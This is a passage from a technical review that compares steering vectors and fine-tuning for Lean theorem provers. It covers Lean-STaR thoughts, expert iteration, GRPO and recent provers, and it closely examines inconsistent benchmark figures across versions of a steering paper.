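They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. None of these is a reasoning task. Adding a random unit vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, and the pattern held for strengths from 0 to 3. They also built a second vector for each trait, using principal component analysis instead. The two vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

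This second result is striking but ambiguous, because two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions would also give similar scores if neither had much effect. The random additions are also a weak test, since a unit vector may be short compared with the steering vector, and most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect. The algebra still holds as long as some directions have no effect and the edit is small.

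If the third coordinate in the small example has no effect on the later layers, then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same effect at the same α. But if an experimenter first rescales both to length 1, as many methods do, the second vector moves the hidden state 18% less along the first two coordinates. A strength tuned for one vector therefore doesn't carry over to another, even when both represent the same feature. An experimenter who tries several ways of building the vector should tune the strength separately for each and count all the combinations as settings tried.

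### Letting the strength depend on the input

A fixed α seems poorly suited to a proof, because a thought may help at a step that needs an idea but add nothing at a step where `ring` closes the goal. Kirtania listed adapting the strength to the complexity of the proof state as future work.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute the strength from the hidden state itself. Their method, CLAS, replaces each hidden state v with

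v′ = v + (w·v + b)d

where d is a steering vector of length 1, and the vector w and number b are learned separately for each layer. The model's weights and d stay fixed. Training adjusts w and b to make a small set of example answers more probable, with ten examples per task in the main experiments. This takes gradient steps, so CLAS isn't training-free even when d is.

The projection rule from the first two versions of the theorem-proving study is a special case of this formula. Setting w = −u and b = z̄ gives a strength of z̄ − v·u, the coefficient in that rule. Those versions already adapted the strength to the input, without having to learn w or b.

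Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks and four models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B, with 50 held-out test prompts per task. On GSM8K, where the aim was step-by-step reasoning, accuracy averaged 76% with CLAS and 42% with a fixed strength. For positive sentiment the two were nearly equal, at 87.5% and 86%, and for pompous vocabulary the fixed strength did better. Hsu and colleagues infer that varying the strength helps mainly on complex tasks.

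The large GSM8K difference doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the input, because the fixed method used one α for all layers, while CLAS learned separate values for each. CLAS also learned from complete worked answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini, while the fixed method used the small tuning set only to score a handful of candidate strengths. Scoring them on so few answers can easily lead to a poor choice of strength. The results also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation above 30 points for both methods.

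Another of their experiments suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning the strength. They replaced the steering vector at each layer with a random direction and trained w and b as before. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.4% using CLAS with random directions, compared with 32.0% for random directions at a fixed strength and 86.5% for CLAS with the real vectors. On GSM8K the random directions were competitive with the real ones. With random directions, CLAS resembles a very small fine-tuning run more than the addition of a known feature. Adapting the strength isn't enough on its own, though. DSAS, an earlier method that learns when to steer but scales everything by a single tuned number, did about as well as a fixed strength in the same tests.

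Feng and colleagues' method, AUSteer, adapts in a simpler way and produces smaller gains. It selects at most 100 coordinates and multiplies each by a factor, so larger coordinates move further. The factor is larger for coordinates that more consistently separate good answers from bad ones. They tested it on common-sense questions and two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and MAWPS. Steering coordinates in the attention heads of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 68.7% to 76.3% on SVAMP and from 84.5% to 91.3% on MAWPS. For Llama 2-7B-Chat, the SVAMP gain was only 1.7 points.

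To see what adaptation contributed, they removed parts of the method on Gemma 2 9B and averaged the results over the arithmetic and common-sense tasks. Scaling all selected coordinates by the same factor lowered the average score by 0.92 points, and adding a fixed vector instead lowered it by 1.91. Choosing the coordinates at random lowered it by 4.88, so in this method where to steer mattered more than how to vary the strength.

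Neither group steered a theorem prover, but the Lean-STaR data would make that fairly easy to try, since its thoughts and tactics could serve as the example answers for CLAS. The useful baselines would be the projection rule and a fixed α chosen separately for each layer, both tuned on the same held-out theorems.

### Fine-tuning has settings too

Fine-tuning also requires the experimenter to choose the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the number of epochs (passes through the data) and the checkpoint to keep. With LoRA, the experimenter also chooses the rank and a scale factor, which is also called α but is unrelated to steering strength. Wu and colleagues trained StepProver for two epochs, with a learning rate that rose to 2×10⁻⁵ over the first 3% of steps and then fell gradually to zero.

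Kirtania and Iyer used the same learning rate for their LoRA baseline, with rank 8 and a scale factor of 16. LoRA often works best at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a sweep might have produced a stronger baseline. They scored the fine-tuned models on miniF2F after each epoch. Reporting all of these scores is a fair way to show how training went, but quoting only the highest would inflate the result, just as picking the best α does. With two ranks and five epochs, for example, the highest score would be picked from ten settings.

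Choosing settings on the test set can favour whichever method was tried with more of them. A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for steering and fine-tuning on the same validation theorems, then runs each method's best setting several times on the test set.

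## How fine-tuning on proof data works

The benefit of fine-tuning a prover depends heavily on what the training examples contain. Early language-model provers learned from the bare tactics in human proofs. Later ones also learned from written reasoning and from proofs they had found themselves.

### Training on states and tactics

The three-tactic proof of C shown earlier would give three training examples. The first pairs the opening state, where the goal is C, with `apply hBC`. The second pairs the state where the goal is B with `apply hAB`, and the third pairs the last state with `exact hA`. For each state s and tactic a, training reduces the loss

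−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to the whole tactic, found by multiplying its token probabilities. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 2.30 to 0.69.

This loss counts only the recorded tactic as correct, even if several others would work from the same state. The states all come from finished proofs, whereas a prover often reaches awkward states produced by its own earlier tactics. The pairs also leave out the reason for each choice. The person who wrote a proof may have tried `nlinarith` after spotting a hidden square, but the data contains only the tactic.

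Lin and colleagues first trained InternLM2-7B this way, making one pass over 231,240 pairs from Mathlib, the main library of human-written Lean proofs. Its score on miniF2F rose from 28.7% to 29.5%, a gain of two theorems. The small gain isn't surprising, because the base model had already seen a lot of Lean code and Mathlib consists mostly of general lemmas, not competition problems.

### Adding a thought before each tactic

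Lean-STaR mainly added the reasoning that human proofs leave out. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 was bad at working out the right reasoning from a proof state alone, so they also gave it the tactic from the human proof and had it write a thought that could have come before that tactic.

The obvious danger is that GPT-4 writes the thoughts with hindsight. A thought like "use this lemma, because it closes the goal" doesn't help a model that doesn't yet know the lemma. GPT-4 was therefore prompted to start from the goal, keep to about two sentences, and avoid naming the tactic or any statement in it. In the prompt's worked example, the goal is to show that the preimage of a whole space under a continuous partial function is open. The sample thought is that continuity makes the preimage of every open set open, and that the whole space is open.

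GPT-4 wrote 52,438 thoughts for steps from 17,256 proofs. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model from the first stage to produce the thought t and the tactic a together, given the state s. The probability of a tactic is now a sum over all the thoughts that might precede it:

π(a | s) = Σₜ π(a | t, s) π(t | s)

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of writing a useful thought, after which it picks the right tactic 70% of the time. Otherwise it writes a useless thought and picks the right tactic 5% of the time. The overall probability of picking the right tactic is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31. Thoughts improve a single step only if this is higher than the probability of picking the right tactic without them. The software doesn't need to calculate the sum, because sampling a thought and then a tactic produces each tactic with its overall probability.

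GPT-4 saw the answer when it wrote the training thoughts, so they lead to the right tactic more reliably than the model's own thoughts will in a new proof. Expert iteration partly corrects this mismatch by training the model on thoughts it wrote without seeing an answer.

In each round, the model attempted each Mathlib theorem 32 times, using at most five tactics per attempt. Lin and colleagues kept up to three successful proofs of each theorem. The five-tactic limit favours theorems with short proofs. The first round yielded 32,231 new triples of state, thought and tactic. Lin and colleagues combined these with the thoughts generated by GPT-4 and used the mixture to fine-tune the plain-pair model again. The second round yielded 19,324 triples, which they used to train the first-round model further.

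The scores below are for miniF2F-test, with parallel sampling at 32×1×50.

| Latest stage of training | Examples added | Pass rate | Theorems out of 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a few examples in the prompt) | – | 28.7% | 70 |
| Plain pairs of state and tactic | 231,240 | 29.5% | 72 |
| GPT-4's thoughts | 52,438 | 32.8% | 80 |
| Expert iteration, first round | 32,231 | 34.0% | 83 |
| Expert iteration, second round | 19,324 | 34.8% | 85 |

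The largest gain, eight theorems, came with GPT-4's thoughts, the second-largest set of examples. Half of that gain was on AMC problems, where the number of problems proved rose from three to seven. No version of the model proved any of the 20 IMO problems.

### How much of the gain comes from the thoughts?

To check whether expert iteration helps without written reasoning, Lin and colleagues ran one round of it with plain pairs of state and tactic. They also repeated the main stages on InternLM2-Plus-7B, a stronger version of the model, this time with 140,000 thoughts from GPT-4o.

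| Training | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-Plus-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairs | 29.5% | 41.3% |
| Plain pairs, then one round of expert iteration | 30.7% | 43.0% |
| Thoughts | 32.8% | 43.4% |
| Thoughts, then one round of expert iteration | 34.0% | 45.5% |

The models that scored 30.7% and 34.0% both had one round of expert iteration, so comparing them shows the effect of adding thoughts. On InternLM2-7B, thoughts add 3.3 points with or without expert iteration, and expert iteration adds 1.2 points with or without thoughts. On the stronger model, thoughts add 2.1 points before expert iteration and 2.5 after it.

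A single difference of 3.3 points could be partly luck. Lin and colleagues don't report how much their scores vary between runs, but the 1.3 points that Wu and colleagues measured for StepProver is a reasonable guess. The four differences average 2.8 points, which would be about three standard errors if the runs were independent.

That estimate is slightly high because the table gives the better of two test-set scores for each model. To use the new proofs, Lin and colleagues tried both training the plain-pair model on old and new thoughts together and training the thought model further on the new ones alone. Joint training did better on the base model (34.0% against 33.2%), and continued training did better on the stronger one (45.5% against 43.9%). With the worse scores, the average benefit of thoughts falls to 2.2 points. Thoughts probably help, but how much is uncertain.

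The experiment also does not control for repeated training data. The thought model had an extra pass over 52,438 tactics along with the thoughts, so some of its gain may come from seeing the tactics again. Training the plain-pair model once more on the same steps, without the thoughts, would have measured this effect.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation, even though GPT-4 or the base model may have seen miniF2F during training. Lin and colleagues examined 112 successful proofs. For 48 of them, the benchmark contains no reference proof to copy. Of the other 64, only seven matched the reference exactly, and six of those consisted of a single standard tactic.

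The benefit of thoughts also depends on how many attempts the prover gets:

| Attempts per theorem | Plain pairs | Lean-STaR, second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 30.7% |
| 32 | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| 64 | 30.3% | 36.1% |

The fully trained model is ahead by only two theorems with one attempt, but by 14 with 64 attempts. Lin and colleagues suggest that thoughts make the attempts more varied. This can raise the final score without making a typical attempt any better. For example, a prover that always proves one of two theorems and never the other averages 50% per attempt, as does one that succeeds half the time on each. After 32 attempts, the first has still proved only one theorem, while the second has almost certainly proved both.

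A test of steering with one attempt per theorem could therefore miss a benefit of written reasoning. It would also be useful to measure how varied the steered proofs are, since a fixed vector pushes every attempt in the same direction.

### A larger loop, with disproofs and a critic

Wu and colleagues used expert iteration on a much larger scale to train InternLM2.5-StepProver, the 2024 prover that Kirtania and Iyer later steered. They started with an earlier prover and about 82,000 problems from Lean-Workbook-Plus, a collection of math problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

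Such translations are often faulty, and some of the resulting statements are false. The search therefore tried to prove each statement and its negation. Proving either one removed both from the pool, so later rounds didn't waste time on statements already known to be false. By the end, the system had proved 10,880 statements and disproved 3,195, together 17.0% of the collection.

The search budget grew from round to round. The first scan allowed at most ten expansions and 50 seconds per problem, enough to solve the easy ones. The limit eventually rose to 2,000 expansions and one hour. After each round, Wu and colleagues retrained the prover on all the proofs found so far. They also searched again for shorter proofs of some theorems, so that the model wouldn't learn the irrelevant steps that the first proofs often contained.

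The critic, the second model that scores proof states, learned from the same searches. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of states, one better than the other, in two forms:

- **Path pairs** come from a single successful proof. A state nearer the end counts as better than one nearer the start, so a path of five states yields ten pairs.
- **Sibling pairs** compare a state on the successful path with one that a different tactic produced from the same point and that didn't lead to a finished proof.

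If V(s) is the critic's score for state s, the usual loss for this kind of training is

−log σ(V(better) − V(worse))

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better state's score rises above the other's. The sibling pairs are not always right, because a state without a finished proof may still be provable if the search never explored it properly. Ranking such a state lower does less damage than labelling it unprovable would.

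The proofs from critic-guided search averaged 4.44 tactics, compared with 1.66 for ordinary best-first search. Wu and colleagues also used the critic to choose which problems to keep working on. In the final stage, the critic scored all the remaining problems, and the search continued only on the half rated most solvable.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MPS-Prover*, took this approach further, with 26 rounds of expert iteration and about 6 million state-tactic pairs. They found that a critic can come to favour common tactics and make the search repeat itself without progress. Their search therefore keeps up to four states at each step, one chosen by the critic and the others by three simple rules, such as taking the state with the shortest text.

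MPS-Prover, which proved 75.8% of miniF2F-test with a very large search budget, was trained without any theorem that had a proof of three tactics or fewer. Leaving these out removed about 40% of the training data without lowering performance, probably because the last steps of long proofs already provide plenty of easy examples. Adding more proofs therefore doesn't always improve a model. This is a particular concern for expert iteration because it finds easy proofs first.

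### Reinforcement learning from the proof checker

Expert iteration usually discards failed attempts, while reinforcement learning also trains on them, making the choices in failed proofs less probable. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to 7-billion-parameter models that write whole proofs. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same theorem with one another.

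For each theorem, the model writes 32 proofs. Lean checks them, and an accepted proof receives a higher reward than a rejected one. GRPO then converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 32 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 32 rewards)

If a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and Lean accepts eight of the 32 proofs, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted proof then has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected proof has an advantage of −0.58. If Lean accepts only one proof, its advantage is 5.57, and each of the 31 failures has an advantage of −0.18. A rare success on a hard theorem therefore has a much larger effect than one of many successes on an easy theorem. If all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the theorem provides no training signal, so the training set has to consist of theorems that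 the model can prove some of the time.

Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of the proofs:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the proof. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a successful proof has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain. This stops one batch of proofs from changing the model too much.

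Every token in a proof has the same advantage, including the tokens in its comments. If Lean accepts a proof with a wrong comment, the update makes that comment more probable too.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on more proofs and on examples of a prover noticing and correcting its own mistakes before applying reinforcement learning. Their best model proved 59.8% of miniF2F-test with 32 samples, 2.2 percentage points more than the prover it started from. That gain of about five theorems covers all the stages of training, so reinforcement learning alone may have contributed less.

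In *Pythagoras-Prover* (June 2026), Leang, Zhao and colleagues also report "only modest gains" from reinforcement learning. Their provers got most of their ability from supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on roughly 800,000 Lean-checked examples, ordered from easy to hard. When an example exceeded the model's 8,192-token limit, they removed the written reasoning and kept the proof.

They then ran GRPO with eight attempts per theorem, using only theorems where between one and five attempts had succeeded. LoRA was unstable at this stage, so they trained all the weights. They finished with a round of supervised LoRA training on about 2 million examples, most of them variations on the earlier problems with proofs the model had written. They didn't check most of these proofs in Lean, but 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 passed.

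Leang and colleagues attribute the modest effect of reinforcement learning to the quality of the supervised data, which left little room for improvement. That is plausible, but they also ran only one pass with few attempts, so a longer run might have achieved more. The more important result for the comparison with steering is that fine-tuning with LoRA can produce a strong prover when there is enough good data, so a weak score for LoRA on a small dataset would be little evidence of the method's limits.

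### Where trained provers stand in late 2026

Newer provers have surpassed Lean-STaR and StepProver. Pythagoras-Prover's 4-billion-parameter model proves 86.1% of miniF2F-test with 32 samples. With 2,048 samples, the 32-billion-parameter version proves 93.0% of miniF2F-test and 93 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench.

Leang and colleagues called this the strongest open-source result on PutnamBench, but a much higher one followed within weeks. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), a freely downloadable prover released in July, has saturated miniF2F and proves 587 PutnamBench problems. Its training included both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In August, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), which the company had fine-tuned to prove properties of computer code, completed PutnamBench. In the process, it found 28 problems whose formal statements didn't match the English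 ones, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections.

A general-purpose model can now do almost as well without extra training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026) describes EasyProver, which is built around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and proved 669 PutnamBench problems. The paper also collects results for other systems, including LongCat-Flash-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5.

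| System | Date | miniF2F-test | PutnamBench | Extra training for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | October 2024 | 65.9% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | – | 87.9% | Yes |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | March 2026 | 97.1% | 41.5% | Yes |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | June 2026 | 93.0% | 13.8% | Yes |
| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 100% | 87.4% | Yes |
| Aleph | August 2026 | – | 100% | Yes, for code |
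| EasyProver | October 2026 | 99.6% | 99.6% | No |

The search budgets differ greatly, and the number of PutnamBench problems ranges from 640 to 672. MiniF2F no longer separates the best systems, and its scores may partly reflect familiarity with the problems. When Leang and colleagues altered the test statements, all five provers they tried did worse, and Pythagoras-Prover-32B fell from 89.8% to 85.0% with 32 samples. However, some of the altered problems may simply have been harder.

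We can't tell from these scores how much fine-tuning contributes, because the systems differ in almost everything else. One important difference is whether a prover can use Lean's error messages to revise its work. Pythagoras-Prover starts every attempt from scratch. In Leang and colleagues' comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2, another trained prover, solved 43 PutnamBench problems in 32 fresh attempts and 57 when it could correct its mistakes, though each corrected attempt also used more computation. Lean-STaR's far lower scores are more informative about training, because Lin and colleagues changed only a few things at a time.

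EasyProver relies heavily on such feedback. Its main agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) inspects proof states, tests several tactics at once and hands lemmas to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these agents. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test the same model with Lean but without the rest of the system, so it is unclear how much the model itself contributed to the results. Although the model received no extra training, its original training may well have included many Lean proofs.

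Ganguly and colleagues generated a harder test of 2,000 statements about the behaviour of real programs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of them with a limit of 30 minutes per statement.

Other groups have found that general-purpose models can do this work. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects, with one attempt per lemma and access to Lean tools. Every model proved at least 45, and one proved all 52. During 2026 the group replaced its fixed sequence of writing, reviewing and proving agents with a lead agent that decides what to delegate.

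The largest example is the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 argument, so they were filling in and formalising known mathematics. One researcher occasionally gave them instructions.

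The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me kept a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies, which the agents could use to choose what to prove next. In a project of this size, organising the work mattered as well as choosing good tactics, and neither a steering vector nor training on single proof steps directly addresses organisation.

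## Steering and fine-tuning compared on theorem proving

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM2-7B on written thoughts, and Kirtania and Iyer steered the same model with a vector made from the same data. Both groups tested on miniF2F-test with parallel sampling at 32×1×50, so their scores can be compared.

| InternLM2-7B | Pass rate | Theorems out of 244 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.7% | 70 | – |
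| Steered | 32.4% | 79 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned on plain pairs, then on GPT-4's thoughts | 32.8% | 80 | 10 |
| The same, then two rounds of expert iteration | 34.8% | 85 | 15 |

Steering came within one theorem of the model fine-tuned on thoughts and gained nine theorems, compared with 15 for the full training recipe. That is a good result for a vector computed using only forward passes. If these scores vary between runs as much as StepProver's do, the gain from steering is about two standard errors. Steering therefore probably helped, but a difference of one theorem is too small to rank it against fine-tuning on thoughts.

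Kirtania and Iyer's baseline score for the unchanged model, 28.7%, is the same as the one in Lean-STaR. If they had run the model again, there would have been only about a one-in-eleven chance that it solved exactly the same number of theorems, so they probably copied the score. In that case, the steered and unsteered scores come from different software, and perhaps from different copies of the benchmark, which could account for some of the nine-theorem difference.

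The unchanged model also proves more theorems with best-first search than with parallel sampling. At 1×32×50, which Lin and colleagues say takes about the same GPU time, best-first search proves 30.3%, or 74 theorems. That is the right baseline if the goal is the most proofs for a given amount of computation. Compared with it, steering gains five theorems and the full training recipe gains 11.

Kirtania and Iyer also steered Llemma, and its pass rate rose from 26.6% to 28.1%, a gain of about four theorems. InternLM2 improved too, but Llemma's gain is so small that it could easily be chance.

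MiniF2F may understate the effect of fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also tested their models on 320 Mathlib theorems kept out of training, and fine-tuning raised the pass rate from 29.7% (95 theorems) to 39.4% (126). Fine-tuning should help more on theorems from the same library as its training data. The steering vector also came from Mathlib proofs, so the same test would show whether steering, too, helps more on Mathlib theorems than on MiniF2F.

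### Where the figures of 27.0% and 29.1% come from

Versions 3 and 4 of the steering paper give much lower scores for the fine-tuned models than the later October 2025 version does. In these earlier versions, the models score 27.0% after training on thoughts and 29.1% after one round of expert iteration, so steering, at 32.4%, seems to win by 5.4 and 3.3 points.

Both numbers appear in an appendix to Lean-STaR, where Lin and colleagues compare search methods:

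| Latest stage of training | Best-first, beam search | Best-first, sampled tokens | Parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| Plain pairs | 30.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| Thoughts | 25.4% | 27.0% | 32.8% |
| Expert iteration, first round | 26.2% | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Expert iteration, second round | 26.2% | 29.5% | 34.8% |

The figures come from the middle column, which the appendix labels "BFS (sampling)". BFS stands for best-first search, and "sampling" refers only to how the model picks the tokens of each tactic. The next column has the scores from parallel sampling, the method used for the steered model's 32.4%.

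When both use the same search method, the fine-tuned models score 32.8% and 34.0%, and steering scores 0.4 and 1.6 points lower. The main table in the October version lists only steered and unsteered models, so it no longer includes the low figures or the comparison with Lean-STaR.

### Why written thoughts upset best-first search

Steering made InternLM2 worse under best-first search. Kirtania and Iyer report that the steered model proved 26.8% of the theorems, or about 65, about nine fewer than the published 74 for the unchanged model. Under parallel sampling, steering gained nine theorems. The abstract of the October version states that steering improves performance under both methods, but for InternLM2 that holds only for parallel sampling.

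The cause is probably the way best-first search ranks proof states. The search scores a state by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote at each step leading to it, then adding up these averages. Each average measures the model's confidence in a tactic if the model writes only the tactic, but if it writes a thought first, most of the tokens averaged are prose.

For example, suppose the model proposes a good tactic of five tokens, each with probability 0.6, and a bad one of five tokens, each with probability 0.2. Their average log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.61, so the search tries the good tactic first. Now put a thought of 40 tokens before each. The good tactic's thought is specific to the problem and averages −1.0 per token, while the bad tactic's thought is a stock phrase and averages −0.8. The averages over all 45 tokens are

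good: (40 × −1.0 + 5 × −0.51) / 45 = −0.95

bad: (40 × −0.8 + 5 × −1.61) / 45 = −0.89

The search now tries the bad tactic first. The tactic makes up only a ninth of the text, so the ranking depends mainly on how predictable the prose is, and predictable prose doesn't necessarily lead to a good tactic. Parallel sampling avoids the problem because it never ranks states.

Beam search does better than sampling tokens for the models without thoughts but worse for the models with thoughts. A possible reason is that beam search keeps the most probable pieces of text as the model writes, and with thoughts these may be 32 wordings of the same idea.

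Best-first search would test both methods more fairly if it scored only the tactic's tokens and ignored the thought, or if it used a critic to score the proof state.

Like the models trained on thoughts, the steered model gained with parallel sampling and lost with best-first search. This is consistent with the vector giving the model much the same habit as training on thoughts does. We can't tell from the loss whether the content of the steered comments matters, since any added prose would disturb the search's ranking.

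### The 18-point gain for StepProver

The largest gain in the steering paper is for InternLM2.5-StepProver. In the October version, Kirtania and Iyer report 48.2% without steering and 66.4% with it, and they label both scores as parallel sampling at 32×1×50. If these reported figures are correct, adding a single vector let the model prove more than 40 additional theorems, even though it had already gone through extensive expert iteration.

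This is hard to believe given the stated budget, which allows at most 1,600 tactics per theorem. Wu and colleagues got 65.9% from the same prover with a budget of 256×32×600, which allows up to 4.9 million. If the stated budget is right, steering matched the prover's best published score with about one three-thousandth of the tactic budget.

The June 2025 version suggests a simpler explanation. It reports 66.39% for 256 steered attempts, which is 162 theorems, the same total as in October. The unsteered score of 48.2% is close to the 47.3% ± 1.1% that Wu and colleagues report for a single best-first attempt at 1×32×600. The October table therefore appears to compare 256 steered attempts with one unsteered attempt. The paper doesn't explain the difference between its versions.

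The June scores can be set beside the published ones for the same number of attempts:

| Attempts | Steered, best-first | Steered, parallel sampling | Unsteered, with critic | Unsteered, no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.2% (120) | 52.4% (128) | 50.7% (124) | – |
| 256 | 65.6% (160) | 66.4% (162) | 65.9% (161) | 59.4% (145) |

The numbers in brackets are theorems. How much steering gained depends on which unsteered score is the right baseline:

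| Comparison | Steered, best-first | Steered, parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|
| October scores as printed | – | about 45 more |
| 256 attempts, baseline without critic | 15 more | 17 more |
| 256 attempts, baseline with critic | 1 fewer | 1 more |
| 2 attempts, baseline with critic | 4 fewer | 4 more |

The best-first scores should probably be compared with the baseline that includes the critic. The smallest budget in the steering paper's StepProver results is two attempts, which is also the smallest that the combined search of Wu and colleagues can use. The steered best-first scores are also close to the critic baseline, 1.5 points below it at two attempts and 0.3 below it at 256. The simplest explanation is that Kirtania and Iyer ran the standard search with the critic, and the vector had little effect.

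Steering looks better if the search was run without a critic. In that case, the unsteered prover would score between 47.3% and 52.6% with two attempts, since those are the published scores for one and four attempts. Steering would therefore make no visible difference at two attempts, but at 256 it would prove about 15 more theorems. The benefit of steering could grow with the number of attempts, as the benefit of the thoughts in Lean-STaR did.

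The parallel sampling scores are harder to judge because the published baselines all come from tree search, and an attempt in one method can take far more or less compute than an attempt in the other. A fair comparison would run the unsteered prover with parallel sampling for 256 attempts on the same software. Without that experiment, even the gain of 17 theorems could come from the search method rather than the vector.

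The October version also claims that steering helps more as the search budget grows. Kirtania and Iyer vary the limit N on expansions and report six proofs with steering against two without it at N = 100, and 162 against 117 at N = 600. The N = 600 pair has the same total of 162, so it probably has the same mismatch. The N = 100 pair can't be the total number of theorems proved, because an earlier and weaker prover from the same family proved 48.8% of the benchmark, about 119 theorems, at 1×32×100. Perhaps two and six are the extra theorems found near that limit, but then they aren't comparable with 117 and 162.

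For stronger models, there is better evidence for fine-tuning on thoughts than for steering. InternLM2-Plus-7B started at 40.9% under parallel sampling. With the same budget, Lin and colleagues raised its score to 45.5%, a gain of 11 theorems, by using thoughts and one round of expert iteration. StepProver is even stronger, so the comparison isn't direct, but the result shows that a model in this range could still benefit from written reasoning.

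### Proof lengths

Kirtania and Iyer sort StepProver's proofs by length:

| Steps in the proof | Under 5 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–30 | Over 30 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 76 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 128 |
| With steering | 83 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 128 |
| With steering, "total" | 94 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 11 | 162 |

The sums were calculated for this report. The last row adds up to 162, which is again the steered total. The other two rows each add up to 128, although the October version reports only about 117 theorems for the unsteered prover.

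The 128 may be the theorems that both versions proved. Steering would then have shortened some proofs, since 83 of these theorems have a steered proof of under five steps and only 76 have an unsteered proof that short. The other 34 steered proofs would be new. But the unsteered prover would have proved at least 128 theorems, or 52.5%, which contradicts the baseline of 48.2%, and the gain would be at most 34 theorems.

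Alternatively, the rows may use different budgets. The June version reports 52.4%, also 128 theorems, for two steered attempts with parallel sampling. If the middle row has two attempts and the last has 256, steering tied with the unsteered prover at 128 theorems each. Either way, the table doesn't support an 18-point gain.

Kirtania and Iyer conclude from the table that steering mainly helps with short proofs, and they suggest that written reasoning adds noisy intermediate steps to long ones. This is plausible, because a wrong comment early in a long proof can affect more later steps. But the evidence is only seven more short proofs and five fewer proofs longer than 15 steps. In the "total" row, the largest relative increase is instead among proofs of 10 to 15 steps, from 10 to 20.

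Whether steering shortens a proof can also depend on whether length is measured in tactics or lines. In mathd_algebra_156, the steered proof has seven top-level steps and the unsteered one has nine, but the steered proof takes up more lines.

### Theorems gained and lost

The steered model proved some theorems that the unsteered model had missed, but failed on others that the unsteered model had proved. Kirtania and Iyer describe this as an increase in both success and failure. On a fixed benchmark, the total number of failures must fall when the number of proved theorems rises, so the increase in failure can only refer to newly failed theorems.

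They suspect the data used to build the vector is biased. A vector built from Mathlib steps may suit some kinds of theorem and push the model in the wrong direction on others. The method is prone to this problem because it applies the same vector to every theorem.

Some theorems would change sides without any steering, though. Suppose the unsteered prover proves theorem i with probability pᵢ in each run. The variance of the number proved is

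Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and this is also the expected number of theorems that the prover proves in one run and misses in the next. For StepProver at 2×32×600, a standard deviation of 1.3 points is about 3.2 theorems, which gives a variance of about ten. Two runs of the unchanged prover should therefore each prove about ten theorems that the other misses. A list of newly failed theorems says something about steering only if it is clearly longer than that, or if the same theorems fail again when the experimenter repeats the runs.

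A user can avoid most of the harm from steering by making half of the attempts with the vector and half without it. Lean accepts any valid proof, so a failed attempt with steering doesn't invalidate a successful one without it. The fair baseline is the unsteered prover with the same total number of attempts. A user can also split attempts between a fine-tuned model and the original, so steering's only advantage here is the convenience of keeping one set of weights.

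### What random vectors do

As a control, Kirtania and Iyer replaced the steering vector with a random one:

| Model | Random vector | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 18.9% | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 21.4% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| StepProver | 40.3% | 48.2% | 66.4% |

The random vector lowered every score by 7 to 8 points. For InternLM2, that is about 18 theorems, twice as many as the real vector gained. Comparing the real vector with the random one therefore overstates the benefit of steering. InternLM2 scored 11.0 points higher with the real vector than with the random one, but 7.3 of those points come from the random vector lowering the score. The real vector's improvement over the unsteered model is 3.7 points.

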